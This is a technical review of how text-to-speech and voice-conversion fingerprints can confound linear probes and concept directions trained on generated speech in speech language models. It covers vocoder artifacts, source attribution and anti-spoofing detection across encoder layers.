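# Synthesis fingerprints as shortcuts for probes trained on generated speech

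## Probes, concept directions and why their training speech is often generated

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on a neural network's internal activations to test whether the network encodes some property of its input. Researchers who study speech models often use synthesised training clips because these are easy to control. Suppose a researcher wants to know how a speech model represents anger. She has a text-to-speech system read two hundred sentences twice each, once angrily and once neutrally, and runs all four hundred clips through the model. She subtracts the average activations for the neutral clips from the average for the angry clips and calls the resulting vector "anger". New angry clips from the same system score high along this vector and neutral ones score low, so the vector appears to represent anger.

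The vector could also be tracking other differences between the angry and neutral clips. The angry clips are probably louder and faster, which may well count as part of anger. But they are also synthetic, and synthesis systems leave traces in their audio that a classifier can use to tell it from a human recording, or to tell one system from another. These traces are the system's *fingerprint*. If the fingerprint changes when the system switches from a neutral to an angry delivery, the subtraction carries that change into the vector, and part of the "anger" vector then describes how the audio was generated.

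Speech from a text-to-speech or voice-conversion system is *generated speech*. *Natural speech* means a recording of a human speaker, whether acted, read or spontaneous.

### Inside a speech language model

A speech language model takes speech as input and may also produce it. Most have three parts in sequence, which Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) trace from end to end in *Heard but Not Heeded*. An audio encoder turns the waveform into a sequence of vectors. A projector converts those vectors to the size the language model takes. The language model then processes them as part of its prompt, alongside the words of the user's instruction. In Qwen2-Audio, an open model, the encoder has 32 layers modelled on the speech recogniser Whisper, and the projector is a single linear map from 1,280 numbers to 4,096. Some models are designed differently, such as Moshi, which takes in and produces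 speech at the same time and works on discrete codes from a neural audio codec at 12.5 frames a second.

The encoder and the language model are both stacks of layers. Each layer takes the vectors from the layer below and outputs new ones, whose numbers are called activations. Moshi's language model has 32 layers, each of which outputs 4,096 numbers per frame. Because clips differ in length, researchers usually average each layer's vectors over time to get one vector per clip. Averaging discards the order of events, which Koduru and colleagues acknowledge may matter for a style such as laughing.

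### Probes and concept directions

Write $h$ for the averaged activation vector of one clip at one layer. The usual linear probe is a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{angry} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $w$ is a vector of weights, $b$ is a number, and $\sigma$ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$ while the speech model stays frozen. Because the probe can only weight and add the activations, high accuracy on held-out clips means that either the property or something that accompanies it in the data is easy to read from them.

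Koduru and colleagues trained such probes on Expresso, a corpus in which human speakers say the same utterances in different styles. The probes classified seven styles, so chance accuracy was 14.3%, and they were tested on speakers absent from training. Their accuracy rose from about 50% at the first encoder layer to between 82% and 85% late in the encoder. When three of the same models were asked to describe the tone, they named the right one only 20% to 54% of the time. A probe therefore measures information in the activations, which the model may make little use of in its answers.

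A simpler recipe needs no training. Take the set $A$ of angry clips and the set $N$ of neutral clips, and at layer $\ell$ compute

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} h_i^{(\ell)} - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j \in N} h_j^{(\ell)}$$

This is the difference-of-means direction. Both $v_\ell$ and the probe's weight vector $w$ are *concept directions*, which are vectors in activation space that a researcher takes to represent a property. To score a new clip for the property, one takes the dot product of its activations with the direction. The vector $v_\ell$ contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of clips, whether or not it relates to anger, because the label "anger" is used only to sort clips into $A$ and $N$.

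Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, computed emotion-minus-neutral directions in Moshi from natural recordings of ten English speakers, with 800 clips per emotion. Directions for different emotions were quite similar, but less so when Kuli computed the two from different speakers. Kuli attributes roughly a third of the similarity to shared speaker identity. Fixed traits of a voice should cancel in the subtraction, since the same ten people also recorded the neutral clips, so this shared part presumably reflects how those speakers depart from their neutral delivery.

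Researchers also use a direction to change what a model does. In *steering*, they add a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. A probe can detect a concept accurately even when adding that concept's direction fails to produce it. In Kuli's experiments, a probe separated angry from neutral clips with an accuracy of about 0.91 at its best layer, yet adding the anger direction made Moshi sound more happy than angry. A separate emotion classifier gave the steered speech an average anger probability of 0.18, compared with 0.72 for real angry recordings. Steering toward sadness worked well, and the steered speech even scored higher for sadness than the real recordings.

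Some contrasts avoid the problem of the audio's origin. *Steering Speech-Language Models* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) finds a direction for the task of transcribing by running the same pool of natural recordings with instructions to transcribe and with instructions for other tasks, then takes the difference between the two sides. Whatever the recordings contain appears on both sides and should cancel on average. This method can't be used for anger, accent or sarcasm, because those contrasts are in the sound itself and the two sides must be different audio.

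The published study closest to the opening example is *ParaGeo* (2026), by Liu, Ou and colleagues. They had GLM-4-Voice, a speech language model, speak eight sentences in 80 requested manners, such as tired, polite or teasing. They checked that the spoken words were correct, fed the audio codes back into the same model, and recorded internal vectors from six of its layers. From each clip's vector they subtracted the average for its sentence, so that the remainder reflected the manner rather than the words. A classifier trained on seven of the sentences identified the manner of the eighth in 9.5% of cases, against 1.25% with shuffled labels. In an earlier test with only six styles, the median accuracy was 85%.

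That is solid evidence of some repeatable structure. It is harder to say what the structure represents, because one model both produced and processed all the speech. The result could reflect GLM-4-Voice's particular way of rendering "tired". It cannot reflect traces of the waveform stage, because the codes went back into the model without being converted to a waveform. Liu and colleagues are careful to call their labels "requested" attributes, and they leave validation by listeners to future work.

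### Text-to-speech and voice conversion

A text-to-speech system takes a written sentence and returns audio of a voice speaking it. The user typically also picks the voice, either from a menu or by supplying a short recording to imitate. Many recent systems also accept a plain-language description of the delivery, such as "angry". The system works in several stages, and the last one produces the waveform, often with a component called a vocoder. Many systems choose randomly among possible outputs, so the same sentence and instruction produce slightly different audio each time.

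Voice conversion replaces the voice in a recording but keeps the words and much of the way the source speaker says them. For *Hearing people speak in different accents biases voice discrimination*, psychologists at McMaster University needed the same people speaking in a British, a Polish and a Mandarin accent, which hardly anyone can do convincingly. They converted recordings of accented speakers to the voices of four men and four women, producing 192 clips in which voice and accent vary independently. The method works because conventional conversion preserves the source accent. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of bias in speech systems, treats this as a limitation, since converting a non-native speaker to a new voice does not remove the accent. The survey also warns that conversion disturbs prosody (the melody, rhythm and loudness of speech) and speaking rate, so the two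 versions of a clip differ in more than the attribute the experimenter meant to change.

### Why experimenters generate their stimuli

Generated speech is attractive mainly because its clips are easy to match. If the angry clips contain different words from the neutral ones, a probe may pick up the words, and if different people speak them, it may pick up the people. Experimenters who work with recordings take care to prevent this. *CoCoEmo* (2026), on emotional speech synthesis, pairs each emotional clip with a neutral one by the same speaker. Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Accent Adaptation in Large Audio Language Models*, subtract recordings with identical transcripts to get an accent direction, and use pairs of speakers who share an accent as a control for ordinary differences between voices. A text-to-speech system can keep the words and voice the same without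 this extra work.

Recorded corpora are also limited to the kinds of speech that someone chose to record. Koduru and colleagues had seven styles, and Kuli had five emotional categories, including neutral. No recorded corpus would have given Liu and colleagues 80 manners of speaking for each of eight sentences. Generated speech is also easy to balance. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), which looks for bias in speech language models, describes a test subset of 180 synthesised clips, with 30 per accent and equal numbers of male and female voices. It also compares the accents on an automatic score of speech quality to check that none of them sounds worse. This is a useful precaution, though two clips with the same score can still carry different synthesis traces.

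Researchers also generate speech to save money and labour. For *Prosodic ABX*, Sun, McIntosh and colleagues (2026) recorded ten native speakers of each of two languages in a studio, saying pairs of words that differ only in stress or pitch accent, and had native speakers review the recordings. They then synthesised the same pairs to test whether generated speech could be a cheaper substitute. Some psycholinguistic experiments require every sentence to have the same speaking rate. Researchers usually add and remove pauses by hand to do this, but *The acceptability and validity of AI-generated psycholinguistic stimuli* recommends AI tools instead.

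Generated speech also lets safety researchers avoid asking people to read threats or requests for weapons aloud. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, used one synthetic voice for all their harmful and benign prompts. Recordings in which only the tone is harmful are even scarcer. Ba, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content*, found no public dataset of speech with harmless words and a toxic delivery. To build one, they had a language model write innocuous sentences and a commercial synthesiser perform them in the voices of suitable characters. They combined 12,816 of these generated clips with 19,745 recordings.

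### How far careful control reaches

Li, Nayak and Coler (2026), in *What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?*, studied which features of delivery make a sentence sound sarcastic. These features change together in natural speech, so they generated 24 sentences in all eight combinations of fast or slow, loud or soft, and lively or flat pitch. They used a single Qwen3-TTS voice and gave the system instructions in plain English.

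Instructions alone gave the researchers limited control. Across the raw candidates, pitch variation averaged about 40 Hz in the lively conditions and 35 Hz in the flat ones, with a standard deviation of 15 to 17 Hz, so the averages differed by roughly 0.3 standard deviations. The researchers therefore generated 100 candidates for every sentence and condition, measured them all, and kept the ones that differed most in the intended feature and least in the others. The final clips had a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation) of 1.14 for pitch variation, 0.81 for loudness and 1.76 for duration, with every unintended difference below 0.25.

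Li and colleagues acknowledge that their check covers only the features they measured and cannot exclude variation in others. They looked at two further measures of voice quality and found no systematic difference. None of these measurements directly tests for a synthesis fingerprint. Their procedure could have introduced one, because they set the randomness of the sampling lower for flat pitch and higher for lively pitch. If that setting affects the audio in any way besides pitch, that effect coincides with the pitch label.

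This probably matters little for their own purpose. They asked 66 people and the audio model Qwen3-Omni to rate how sarcastic the clips sounded, and found that loudness raised the human ratings and slowness raised the model's. But a probe trained on the same clips would have thousands of activation values per clip, and any small, consistent difference among them could lower its training error, including differences that no listener would notice.

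### Shortcuts

A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not the property the label names. Shortcuts occur in recorded speech as well as generated speech. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes emotion probes whose emotional clips all come from one corpus and whose neutral clips all come from another. A probe could do well on that task by detecting differences between the corpora, such as their microphones and rooms, without any sensitivity to emotion. It is unknown whether the probes did this, and accuracy on more clips from the same two corpora could not show whether they did.

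Generated speech can cause two problems. The first is that the probe detects the synthesis, which can happen only if the fingerprint varies with the label. The worst case is generating one class and recording the other, and using a different system for each class is nearly as bad. In the opening example, a single system produced both classes, so any trace that is the same in angry and neutral clips cancels in the subtraction, and only traces that change with the delivery can get into the vector. This protects the probe, but how well depends on how steady the fingerprint is across deliveries, which the researcher has not measured.

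The other possibility is that the probe learns how one system renders the concept, which can happen even when the audio is flawless. If the system always renders anger as loud speech with clipped vowels, the resulting direction will track those features and miss a person whose anger is slow and quiet. The synthesis system is like a single actor, and Kuli's result suggests that an emotion direction retains traits of its speakers even when it comes from ten humans.

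The two faults need different remedies. Better audio, or removing the fingerprint from the activations, would help a probe that detects synthesis. Neither would help a probe that has learned how one system renders anger, which needs more varied performances. Either fault can lower accuracy on human recordings, so a researcher can't tell from a poor score alone which fault the probe has.

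## What traces a synthesis system leaves in speech

Every stage of a synthesis system adds errors of its own. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aliasing-Free Neural Audio Synthesis*, describe two stages. An acoustic model turns the text into an intermediate representation, often a spectrogram, which records how much energy each frequency band has at each moment. A vocoder then turns the spectrogram into a waveform. Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Distinguishing Neural Speech Synthesis Models Through Fingerprints in Speech Waveforms*, compare each stage with an imaginary perfect version, marked with a star:

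$$a(x) = a^*(x) + \epsilon_a(x), \qquad v(a(x)) = v^*(a(x)) + \epsilon_v(a(x))$$

Here $x$ is the text, $a$ is the acoustic model, and $v$ is the vocoder. Each error term $\epsilon$ contains random noise, which averages out over many clips, and a part that recurs from clip to clip, which is that stage's fingerprint.

### From text to spectrogram

CosyVoice 2, an open text-to-speech system from Alibaba, splits the first stage in two. A language model takes the text and predicts speech tokens, 25 per second of audio. Each token is an entry in a fixed list of short speech sounds. A second network converts the tokens to a spectrogram. The tokens mainly carry the words and the broad shape of the delivery, so the second network fills in most of the detail of the voice, guided by a short recording of the speaker.

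Older systems lose variety at this stage. FastSpeech 2, for example, predicts a duration for every speech sound, and its developers trained the predictor to minimise squared error. The best guess under squared error is the average:

$$\arg\min_{\hat y}\ \mathbb{E}\big[(y - \hat y)^2 \mid x\big] = \mathbb{E}[y \mid x]$$

If speakers hold a certain vowel for 80 milliseconds half the time and for 140 the other half, the system predicts the average, 110, every time. This averaging makes the timing regular, flattens the pitch and blurs the spectrum. The blurring, called over-smoothing, makes speech sound muffled. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (Negroni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a neural vocoder can also cause over-smoothing if its training rewards closeness to natural spectra.

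Newer systems avoid some of the averaging because they choose at random among plausible outputs. The spectrogram network in CosyVoice 2 uses a method called flow matching. In training, it receives a mixture of random noise $x_0$ and a natural spectrogram $x_1$:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

The network takes the mixture, $t$ and the tokens, and learns to predict $x_1 - x_0$, the direction from the noise to the speech. To generate a clip, the system starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps. Different noise leads to a different spectrogram, so the output is one plausible rendering rather than the average of them all. Some smoothing may remain, however, because the network is trained with squared error and the system takes a limited number of steps.

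F5-TTS, another open system, applies flow matching directly to the text, without speech tokens. By default, it sets the clip's length in advance, based on the length of the text and the pace of the reference recording. Sentences in the same voice therefore tend to have nearly the same speaking rate.

### From spectrogram to waveform

A spectrogram leaves out phase, the point each component of the sound has reached in its cycle at a given moment. The vocoder has to supply it, and Gu and colleagues note that many neural vocoders do so without modelling it explicitly. The ear is fairly insensitive to phase, so speech can sound right even when the vocoder makes phase errors.

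Spectrograms also lose the small irregularities of a human voice. The vocal folds never open and close at exactly equal intervals, and *jitter* measures how much the length $T_i$ of one cycle differs from the next, relative to the average length:

$$\text{jitter} = \frac{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} |T_{i+1} - T_i|}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} T_i}$$

*Shimmer* is the equivalent for the amplitude of the cycles. The *harmonics-to-noise ratio* compares the periodic part of the voice with the breathy or rough part. A typical spectrogram frame covers about 43 milliseconds, or eight to nine cycles of a voice at 200 Hz, so it captures little of how one cycle differs from the next. The vocoder fills in irregularities like those in its training data. The three measures may be too high or too low, and it is hard to predict which without measuring the particular system.

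Upsampling is the best-understood source of traces. A spectrogram may have 86 frames a second and the waveform 22,050 samples, so the vocoder has to lengthen its input by a factor of 256. MelGAN, an early neural vocoder, does this in four layers that multiply the rate by 8, 8, 2 and 2. This factor is called the layer's stride. Each layer is a transposed convolution, which replaces every input value with a copy of a short pattern of learned weights (the kernel), scaled by that value, and adds the copies where they overlap.

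*Upsampling artifacts in neural audio synthesis* (Pons, Pascual and colleagues, 2020) shows with small examples why transposed convolutions produce periodic patterns. If the kernel is three ones, the stride is two and the input is a constant signal of ones, every second output value is the sum of two overlapping copies of the kernel, while the others come from only one. Away from the edges, the output therefore alternates 2, 1, 2, 1, which adds a tone that was not in the input. A kernel whose length is a multiple of the stride evens out the overlap, but it still produces a tone if its weights differ. With three random weights and a stride of three, for example, a constant input produces the same three numbers repeatedly.

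The frequencies of these tones follow from the layer's arithmetic. A transposed convolution with stride $s$ is equivalent to inserting $s-1$ zeros between the input samples and then filtering the result with the kernel, as *Tracing Decoder Artifacts for Compact Synthetic Speech Screening* (2026) explains. Let $X(f)$ be the spectrum of an input with $f_{\text{in}}$ samples per second. The spectrum of any sampled signal repeats every $f_{\text{in}}$, and the repeats normally lie out of range. Inserting zeros raises the sampling rate without changing the spectrum, which brings the repeats into range:

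$$Y(f) = H(f)\,X(f), \qquad X(f + f_{\text{in}}) = X(f)$$

Here $Y$ is the output spectrum and $H$ is the frequency response of the kernel. If the input has a constant offset, which is energy at frequency zero, copies of it appear as steady tones at $f_{\text{in}}$, $2f_{\text{in}}$ and so on.

With MelGAN's strides, the four upsampling layers receive features at about 86, 689, 5,512.5 and 11,025 samples a second. *Tracing Decoder Artifacts for Compact Synthetic Speech Screening* lists 5,512.5 Hz as a possible tone from the third upsampling layer of OpenVoice, a voice-cloning system. Many speech models take audio at 16,000 samples a second, which preserves frequencies up to 8,000 Hz, so a tone at 5,512.5 Hz would reach them but one at 11,025 Hz would not.

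Research on generated music has taken this analysis furthest. *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025) proves that such layers produce small peaks in the spectrum, and *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (2026) describes the pattern of peaks as depending only on the architecture, not on the learned weights. The architecture does determine where the peaks can occur, but their height also depends on $H(f)$, which training shapes, and a kernel with zero response at those frequencies would remove them. Pons and colleagues saw strong tones in untrained networks and found that training largely overcame them in models that separate songs into instruments. In informal listening, some tones remained, mostly in silent passages and with unfamiliar sounds. Even weak peaks are easy to find when they are evenly spaced. *MUSEBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for detecting generated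 music, takes the Fourier transform of the spectrum, which turns such peaks into clear spikes.

A different kind of layer may only exchange one trace for another. Interpolating between samples avoids the tones but weakens the high frequencies. Activation functions cause trouble as well. A common one, ReLU, sets negative values to zero, and Gu and colleagues work out what this does to a pure sine wave:

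$$\max(0, \sin\theta) = \frac{1}{\pi} + \frac{1}{2}\sin\theta - \frac{2}{\pi}\left(\frac{\cos 2\theta}{3} + \frac{\cos 4\theta}{15} + \frac{\cos 6\theta}{35} + \cdots\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the phase of the wave. The $1/\pi$ is a constant offset of the kind that upsampling copies into tones. The terms in brackets begin an infinite series of harmonics, and those above half the sampling rate fold back to lower frequencies. Gu and colleagues built a vocoder that suppresses these artifacts. It beat existing systems on singing and music but only matched them on speech. Speech vocoders can apparently produce such artifacts with little loss of quality, so their developers have little reason to remove them.

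Many recent systems end in a codec decoder instead of a vocoder. A neural audio codec compresses sound into discrete codes and reconstructs it from them, and a language model can learn to generate the codes. Codecs often work in rounds. The first code gives a rough approximation, each later code encodes the remaining error, and any error left after the last round is lost. In *Towards Neural Audio Codec Source Parsing*, Phukan, Girish and colleagues (2025) treat the number of quantisers (one per round), the bitrate and the sampling rate as traces, and train models to estimate them from the audio. They report that detectors trained on vocoder output do worse on codec output, so codec and vocoder traces probably differ a good deal.

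Negroni and colleagues tested how many of these faults occur in actual text-to-speech systems. They used signal processing to imitate one fault at a time in natural recordings, and trained a small classifier to detect each. They didn't train on generated speech because it would have mixed several faults together. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally frequent (50% is chance). The rate was 6.2% for phase, 6.6% for over-smoothing, about 23% each for tones and uneven energy, and 29% for pitch on older systems chosen because they should show the fault.

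In two newer collections, the phase and over-smoothing classifiers still flagged speech from many systems. The energy classifier rarely flagged any, and the tone classifier flagged only particular families of systems, such as those using the WaveGlow vocoder. The classifiers also flagged some natural recordings made outside a studio, so these faults are not unique to synthesis.

### What voice conversion keeps

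Voice conversion starts from a recording, but usually none of the recording's waveform reaches the output. The system in *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026) reduces the source to content tokens and combines them with a vector for the speaker, a vector for the emotion and a predicted pitch contour. The vocoder BigVGAN then generates a new waveform from these, so the output keeps the source's words but not its phase or the cycle-to-cycle detail of the voice.

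The voice conversion system kNN-VC preserves the source speaker's timing because it works frame by frame. It encodes every 20 milliseconds of the source speech with WavLM, a self-supervised speech model (an encoder trained on unlabelled audio). It then replaces each encoding with an average of the most similar ones from the target speaker, and a vocoder turns the sequence into sound. The converted speech can therefore have a human speaker's rhythm and the full set of vocoder traces.

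### Background, loudness, format and watermarks

Some traces come from how the audio is produced and stored. Developers often train text-to-speech systems on clean recordings, so the output lacks room noise and the pauses can be almost silent. Negroni and colleagues noticed this in speech generated with the acoustic model Tacotron 2 and the vocoder WaveGrad. Loudness can also differ from that of real recordings, because no speaker is moving toward or away from a microphone. Negroni and colleagues trimmed the silence at both ends of their training recordings and scaled every clip to the same peak so that the classifiers could not use either cue.

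Sampling rate can also distinguish synthetic speech from recordings. A system that generates 16,000 samples a second cannot produce frequencies above 8,000 Hz, whereas a studio recording at 48,000 samples a second can contain frequencies up to 24,000 Hz. Resampling all clips to one rate hides the difference only if that rate is no higher than the lowest original rate.

Developers also add traces on purpose. Watermarks such as Google DeepMind's SynthID and Meta's AudioSeal alter the audio in a way that software can detect but listeners are not supposed to notice. *Perceptible or Not?* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these active marks from passive fingerprints, which generators leave unintentionally. The distinction matters in forensics but makes little difference when training a probe, which can learn either kind of trace. If only one class of clips comes from a synthesiser that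 watermarks its output, the watermark predicts the label.

### Telling systems apart

Attribution researchers try to identify which system produced a clip. An early study, *An Initial Investigation for Detecting Vocoder Fingerprints of Fake Audio* (Yan, Yi and colleagues, 2022), kept the acoustic model fixed and generated Chinese speech with eight vocoders. Its best classifier reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 99.99% on speakers absent from training.

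Zhang and colleagues then separated the vocoder's fingerprint from the acoustic model's. They trained three acoustic models and four vocoder designs on LibriTTS, a corpus of English speech, and had a classifier identify the source. It recognised the vocoder design with an F1 score of 98.4%. It scored 95.7% when distinguishing four copies of one vocoder that differed only in their random training seed. When every clip came through the same vocoder, it scored 99.8% at identifying the acoustic model.

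When the classifier was trained on one vocoder and tested on two others, its score for identifying the acoustic model fell to 10%. Its recall was 25%, about what it would get by giving nearly every clip the same one of four labels, the fourth presumably being natural speech. In the reverse test, with familiar vocoders and a new acoustic model, it still scored 98.4% for identifying the vocoder.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the vocoder's fingerprint can mask the acoustic model's. "Mask" may be too strong, because a classifier trained on three vocoders together recovered the acoustic model at 99.0% on new clips from the same three. The acoustic model's traces were evidently still in the audio, and the failure came from fitting the classifier to a single vocoder.

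The vocoder may also matter less in current systems. *Tracing and Relearning Detection Evidence in Text-to-Speech Systems* (2026) examined F5-TTS with BigVGAN. Generating the spectrogram changed a detector's separation of natural and generated speech more than passing natural spectrograms through the vocoder did. This result concerns detection in one pipeline, so it doesn't contradict the 2023 result on attribution, but it is evidence against treating the fingerprint as only a vocoder problem.

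Pizarro, Laszkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lightweight Detection and Model Attribution of Synthetic Speech via Residual Statistical Fingerprints*, found fingerprints without training a neural network at all. For each clip $x$, they average the log spectrum over time to get $E_x$. They do the same for a filtered copy $f(x)$, for instance with everything above 1,000 Hz attenuated, and subtract. A system's fingerprint is the mean of these residuals over $N$ of its clips:

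$$R^{(i)} = E_{x^{(i)}} - E_{f(x^{(i)})}, \qquad \hat F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R^{(i)}$$

They then measure how far a new clip's residual $R$ is from the fingerprint:

$$d(R, \hat F) = \sqrt{(R-\hat F)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1} (R-\hat F)}$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the system's own residuals, so a deviation counts less in directions where the system's clips vary a lot.

The method was scored by AUROC, the probability that a clip from the target system lies closer to the fingerprint than a clip from another source (0.5 is chance). AUROC was 1.00 on ten systems imitating one English speaker. With 100 clips per fingerprint, it was at least 0.96 on all four collections. Errors were concentrated among systems with similar components. AUROC was only 0.79 when clips from one system were compared with the fingerprint of another that used the same vocoder, WORLD.

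Like the method for computing a difference-of-means direction, this procedure averages each clip over time and then averages across clips. Here the fingerprint remains after both steps. The two hundred angry clips in the opening example would be more than enough to estimate a fingerprint.

MP3 encoding at 128 kbit/s lowered the AUROC to between 0.57 and 0.79, and re-estimating the fingerprints on MP3 clips restored it to at least 0.97. A difference in file format between two sets of clips can therefore be mistaken for a difference between systems.

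### Fingerprints that listeners cannot hear

Li and colleagues asked whether attributing a clip to its generator depends on anything audible. They rendered 2,500 utterances by ten speakers with each of ten generators: two vocoders, two voice-conversion systems and six text-to-speech systems, including CosyVoice 2, Qwen3-TTS and F5-TTS. Their best classifier, built on the frozen speech model w2v-BERT, identified the correct generator for 99.7% of test clips, where chance is 10%. Its accuracy was 85.7% on speakers from a different corpus.

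The researchers then altered the clips in ways that people should barely notice. Rounding the waveform to 10 bits with a little added noise reduced the accuracy of the w2v-BERT classifier by 48.2% and that of a classifier built on WavLM by 29.9%. Twenty listeners compared altered clips with the originals and consistently noticed only the heaviest smoothing of the spectrum. The two classifiers relied on different traces. Slight changes of phase reduced the WavLM classifier's accuracy by up to 19.4%, but the w2v-BERT classifier's by no more than 2.4%.

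Li and colleagues conclude that imperceptible fingerprints are the more reliable guide to a clip's source. They have good evidence that the fingerprints persist. The classifier relied on overlapping regions of the spectrogram across speakers and sentences, and its accuracy fell by at most 6% when the researchers regenerated the clips with new random seeds. But the fingerprints are not a robust guide, because a little added noise lowers the classifier's accuracy. Accuracy may also have fallen simply because the noisy clips were unlike those in training. Li and colleagues reply that the drop varied greatly between generators, which points to specific traces, although a general effect of noise could also be larger for some generators than others.

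To test audible traces, Li and colleagues used two of the systems to generate happy, sad and angry versions of neutral clips. The classifier's accuracy changed by 1% or less with CosyVoice 2. With HiggsAudioV3, the angry prompt lowered it by 4% on the first corpus and 18.5% on the second, and the happy prompt lowered it by 11.9% on the second. The large changes matter more for a probe, although Li and colleagues stress the small ones. Some of what the classifier recognised in HiggsAudioV3 evidently changed with the emotion, so it would not cancel in the subtraction in the opening example.

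Speech can sound natural and still carry a strong fingerprint. Developers train and choose their systems by how the speech sounds, so an inaudible trace can persist from one version to the next. Automatic quality scores don't reliably catch such traces either. The 10-bit clips lost only about 0.2 points on DNSMOS, which uses a five-point scale, while the w2v-BERT classifier lost nearly half its correct answers.

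## How well speech models encode the difference between generated and natural speech

The classifier that identified a clip's generator with 99.7% accuracy used the activations of a frozen speech model, so at least one encoder evidently preserves fingerprints. Most of what researchers know about how much survives, and at which layers, comes from anti-spoofing, the detection of speech generated or replayed to impersonate someone. Anti-spoofing began as protection for speaker verification systems, which accept or reject people by their voices.

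Much of the work uses data from ASVspoof, a series of challenges whose organisers publish large collections of natural and generated speech. They number the synthesis systems (A01, A02 and so on), call each one an attack, and keep some out of the training data to test detectors on systems they weren't trained on. ASVspoof treats replayed recordings as a separate problem because a replayed voice is human and carries traces of a loudspeaker and a room rather than of a synthesis system.

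A detector gives each clip a score $s$, with higher scores for clips more likely to be generated, and flags every clip that scores at least $\tau$. It can then make two kinds of error:

$$P_{\text{miss}}(\tau) = P(s < \tau \mid \text{generated}), \qquad P_{\text{fa}}(\tau) = P(s \ge \tau \mid \text{natural})$$

Raising $\tau$ increases the miss rate and reduces the false alarm rate. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two are equal, and it does not depend on the proportion of generated clips in the test. An EER of 80% means that the scores mostly rank natural clips as more synthetic than generated ones.

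A low EER on each of several corpora doesn't guarantee that a score means the same thing in all of them, because the EER uses whichever threshold balances the errors on each test set. In *VeriSpoof*, Xiao and Dang (2026) trained an audio language model to detect generated speech. They tested VeriSpoof-Plus, the version with more training data, on sixteen collections with a single threshold. It flagged 92.9% of the natural Russian audiobook recordings in one collection as generated, even though its EER was at most 1.95% within each language of that collection. The scores of the natural and generated Russian recordings had shifted together.

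### Small classifiers on speech encoders

Most current detectors put a small classifier on top of a self-supervised speech encoder, a design that Won (2026) calls fairly standard in *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?*. In an influential early example, *Automatic speaker verification spoofing and deepfake detection using wav2vec 2.0*, Tak, Todisco and colleagues (2022) replaced the filters at the front of an existing detector, AASIST, with wav2vec 2.0, an encoder originally trained only on natural speech. After further improvements to both versions, the equal error rate (EER) on the ASVspoof 2021 logical access data (text-to-speech and voice conversion, sent through various transmission codecs) was 0.82% with wav2vec 2.0 and 7.65% with the filters. On the 2021 deepfake data, with over 100 generation algorithms, the wav2vec 2.0 version reached 2.85%. But Tak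 and colleagues retrained the encoder along with the detector, so their result doesn't show what the original encoder represented.

In *Towards generalisable and calibrated audio deepfake detection with self-supervised representations*, Pascu, Stan and colleagues (2023) kept the encoder frozen, averaged its last layer over time and fitted a logistic regression, the same method researchers use to probe for emotion. Their largest encoder, the two-billion-parameter XLS-R, produced 1,920 features per clip. The probe had an equal error rate (EER) of 0.5% on its training corpus's test set and averaged 8.8% over eight datasets. RawNet2, a detector with 25 million trainable parameters that learns its features from the waveform, averaged 30.9%.

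Encoders trained on natural speech represent synthesis errors well, which is a little surprising. Won's explanation is that these encoders learn by predicting hidden stretches of speech, which requires them to represent the timing and harmonic structure of human voices closely. Vocoders still violate these regularities. The explanation is plausible, but Won did not test it.

### Layer by layer through WavLM

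Researchers who look for a concept direction usually probe every layer and keep the best. Mallat, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting SSL Representations for Spoof Detection*, did the same for generated speech, using a frozen copy of WavLM Base. This encoder has twelve transformer layers, numbered 1 to 12, plus an input layer numbered 0. For each clip $i$ and layer $\ell$ they computed the mean and the standard deviation of the 768 activations over time and joined them:

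$$z_i^{(\ell)} = \big[\,\text{mean}_t\, h_{i,t}^{(\ell)}\,;\ \text{std}_t\, h_{i,t}^{(\ell)}\,\big] \in \mathbb{R}^{1536}$$

Unlike a plain average, the standard deviation keeps some information about how much the activations fluctuate. One linear classifier per layer was then trained on ASVspoof 5, a collection of crowd-sourced speech. Its training set contains speech from eight synthesis systems, its development set from eight others, and its evaluation set from another sixteen.

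Detection generally improved with depth. Layer 11 was best, with an EER of 3.33% on the development data and 6.07% on the evaluation data, and layer 12 was slightly worse at 7.3%. Mallat and colleagues also searched all 8,191 combinations of layers. The three combinations they list as best, each of five layers, had EERs of 2.0% to 2.2% on the development data and 6.1% to 7.25% on the evaluation data. On the evaluation data, they beat all thirteen layers combined, which had an EER of 8.08%, but did not beat layer 11 alone.

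The pattern differs a good deal between systems. Attack A12 uses unit selection, an older technique that joins fragments of recorded speech. Early layers ranked its output as more natural than natural speech, with an EER of up to about 80%, but in late layers the EER fell to about 5%. The early layers may have failed because they respond to short stretches of sound, and each fragment is a human recording.

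Three neural text-to-speech attacks, A22 (a variant of ToucanTTS), A24 (built on speech recognition) and A28 (a pre-trained YourTTS), showed the opposite pattern. They were easier to detect in the middle layers, and their EER exceeded roughly 30% in the later ones. Mallat and colleagues suggest that systems trained on more data produce convincing voice quality but still leave spectral or prosodic traces, which the middle layers represent better. If so, a researcher can't avoid the fingerprint by choosing a layer where one system's traces are weak, because another system's traces may be easy to detect there.

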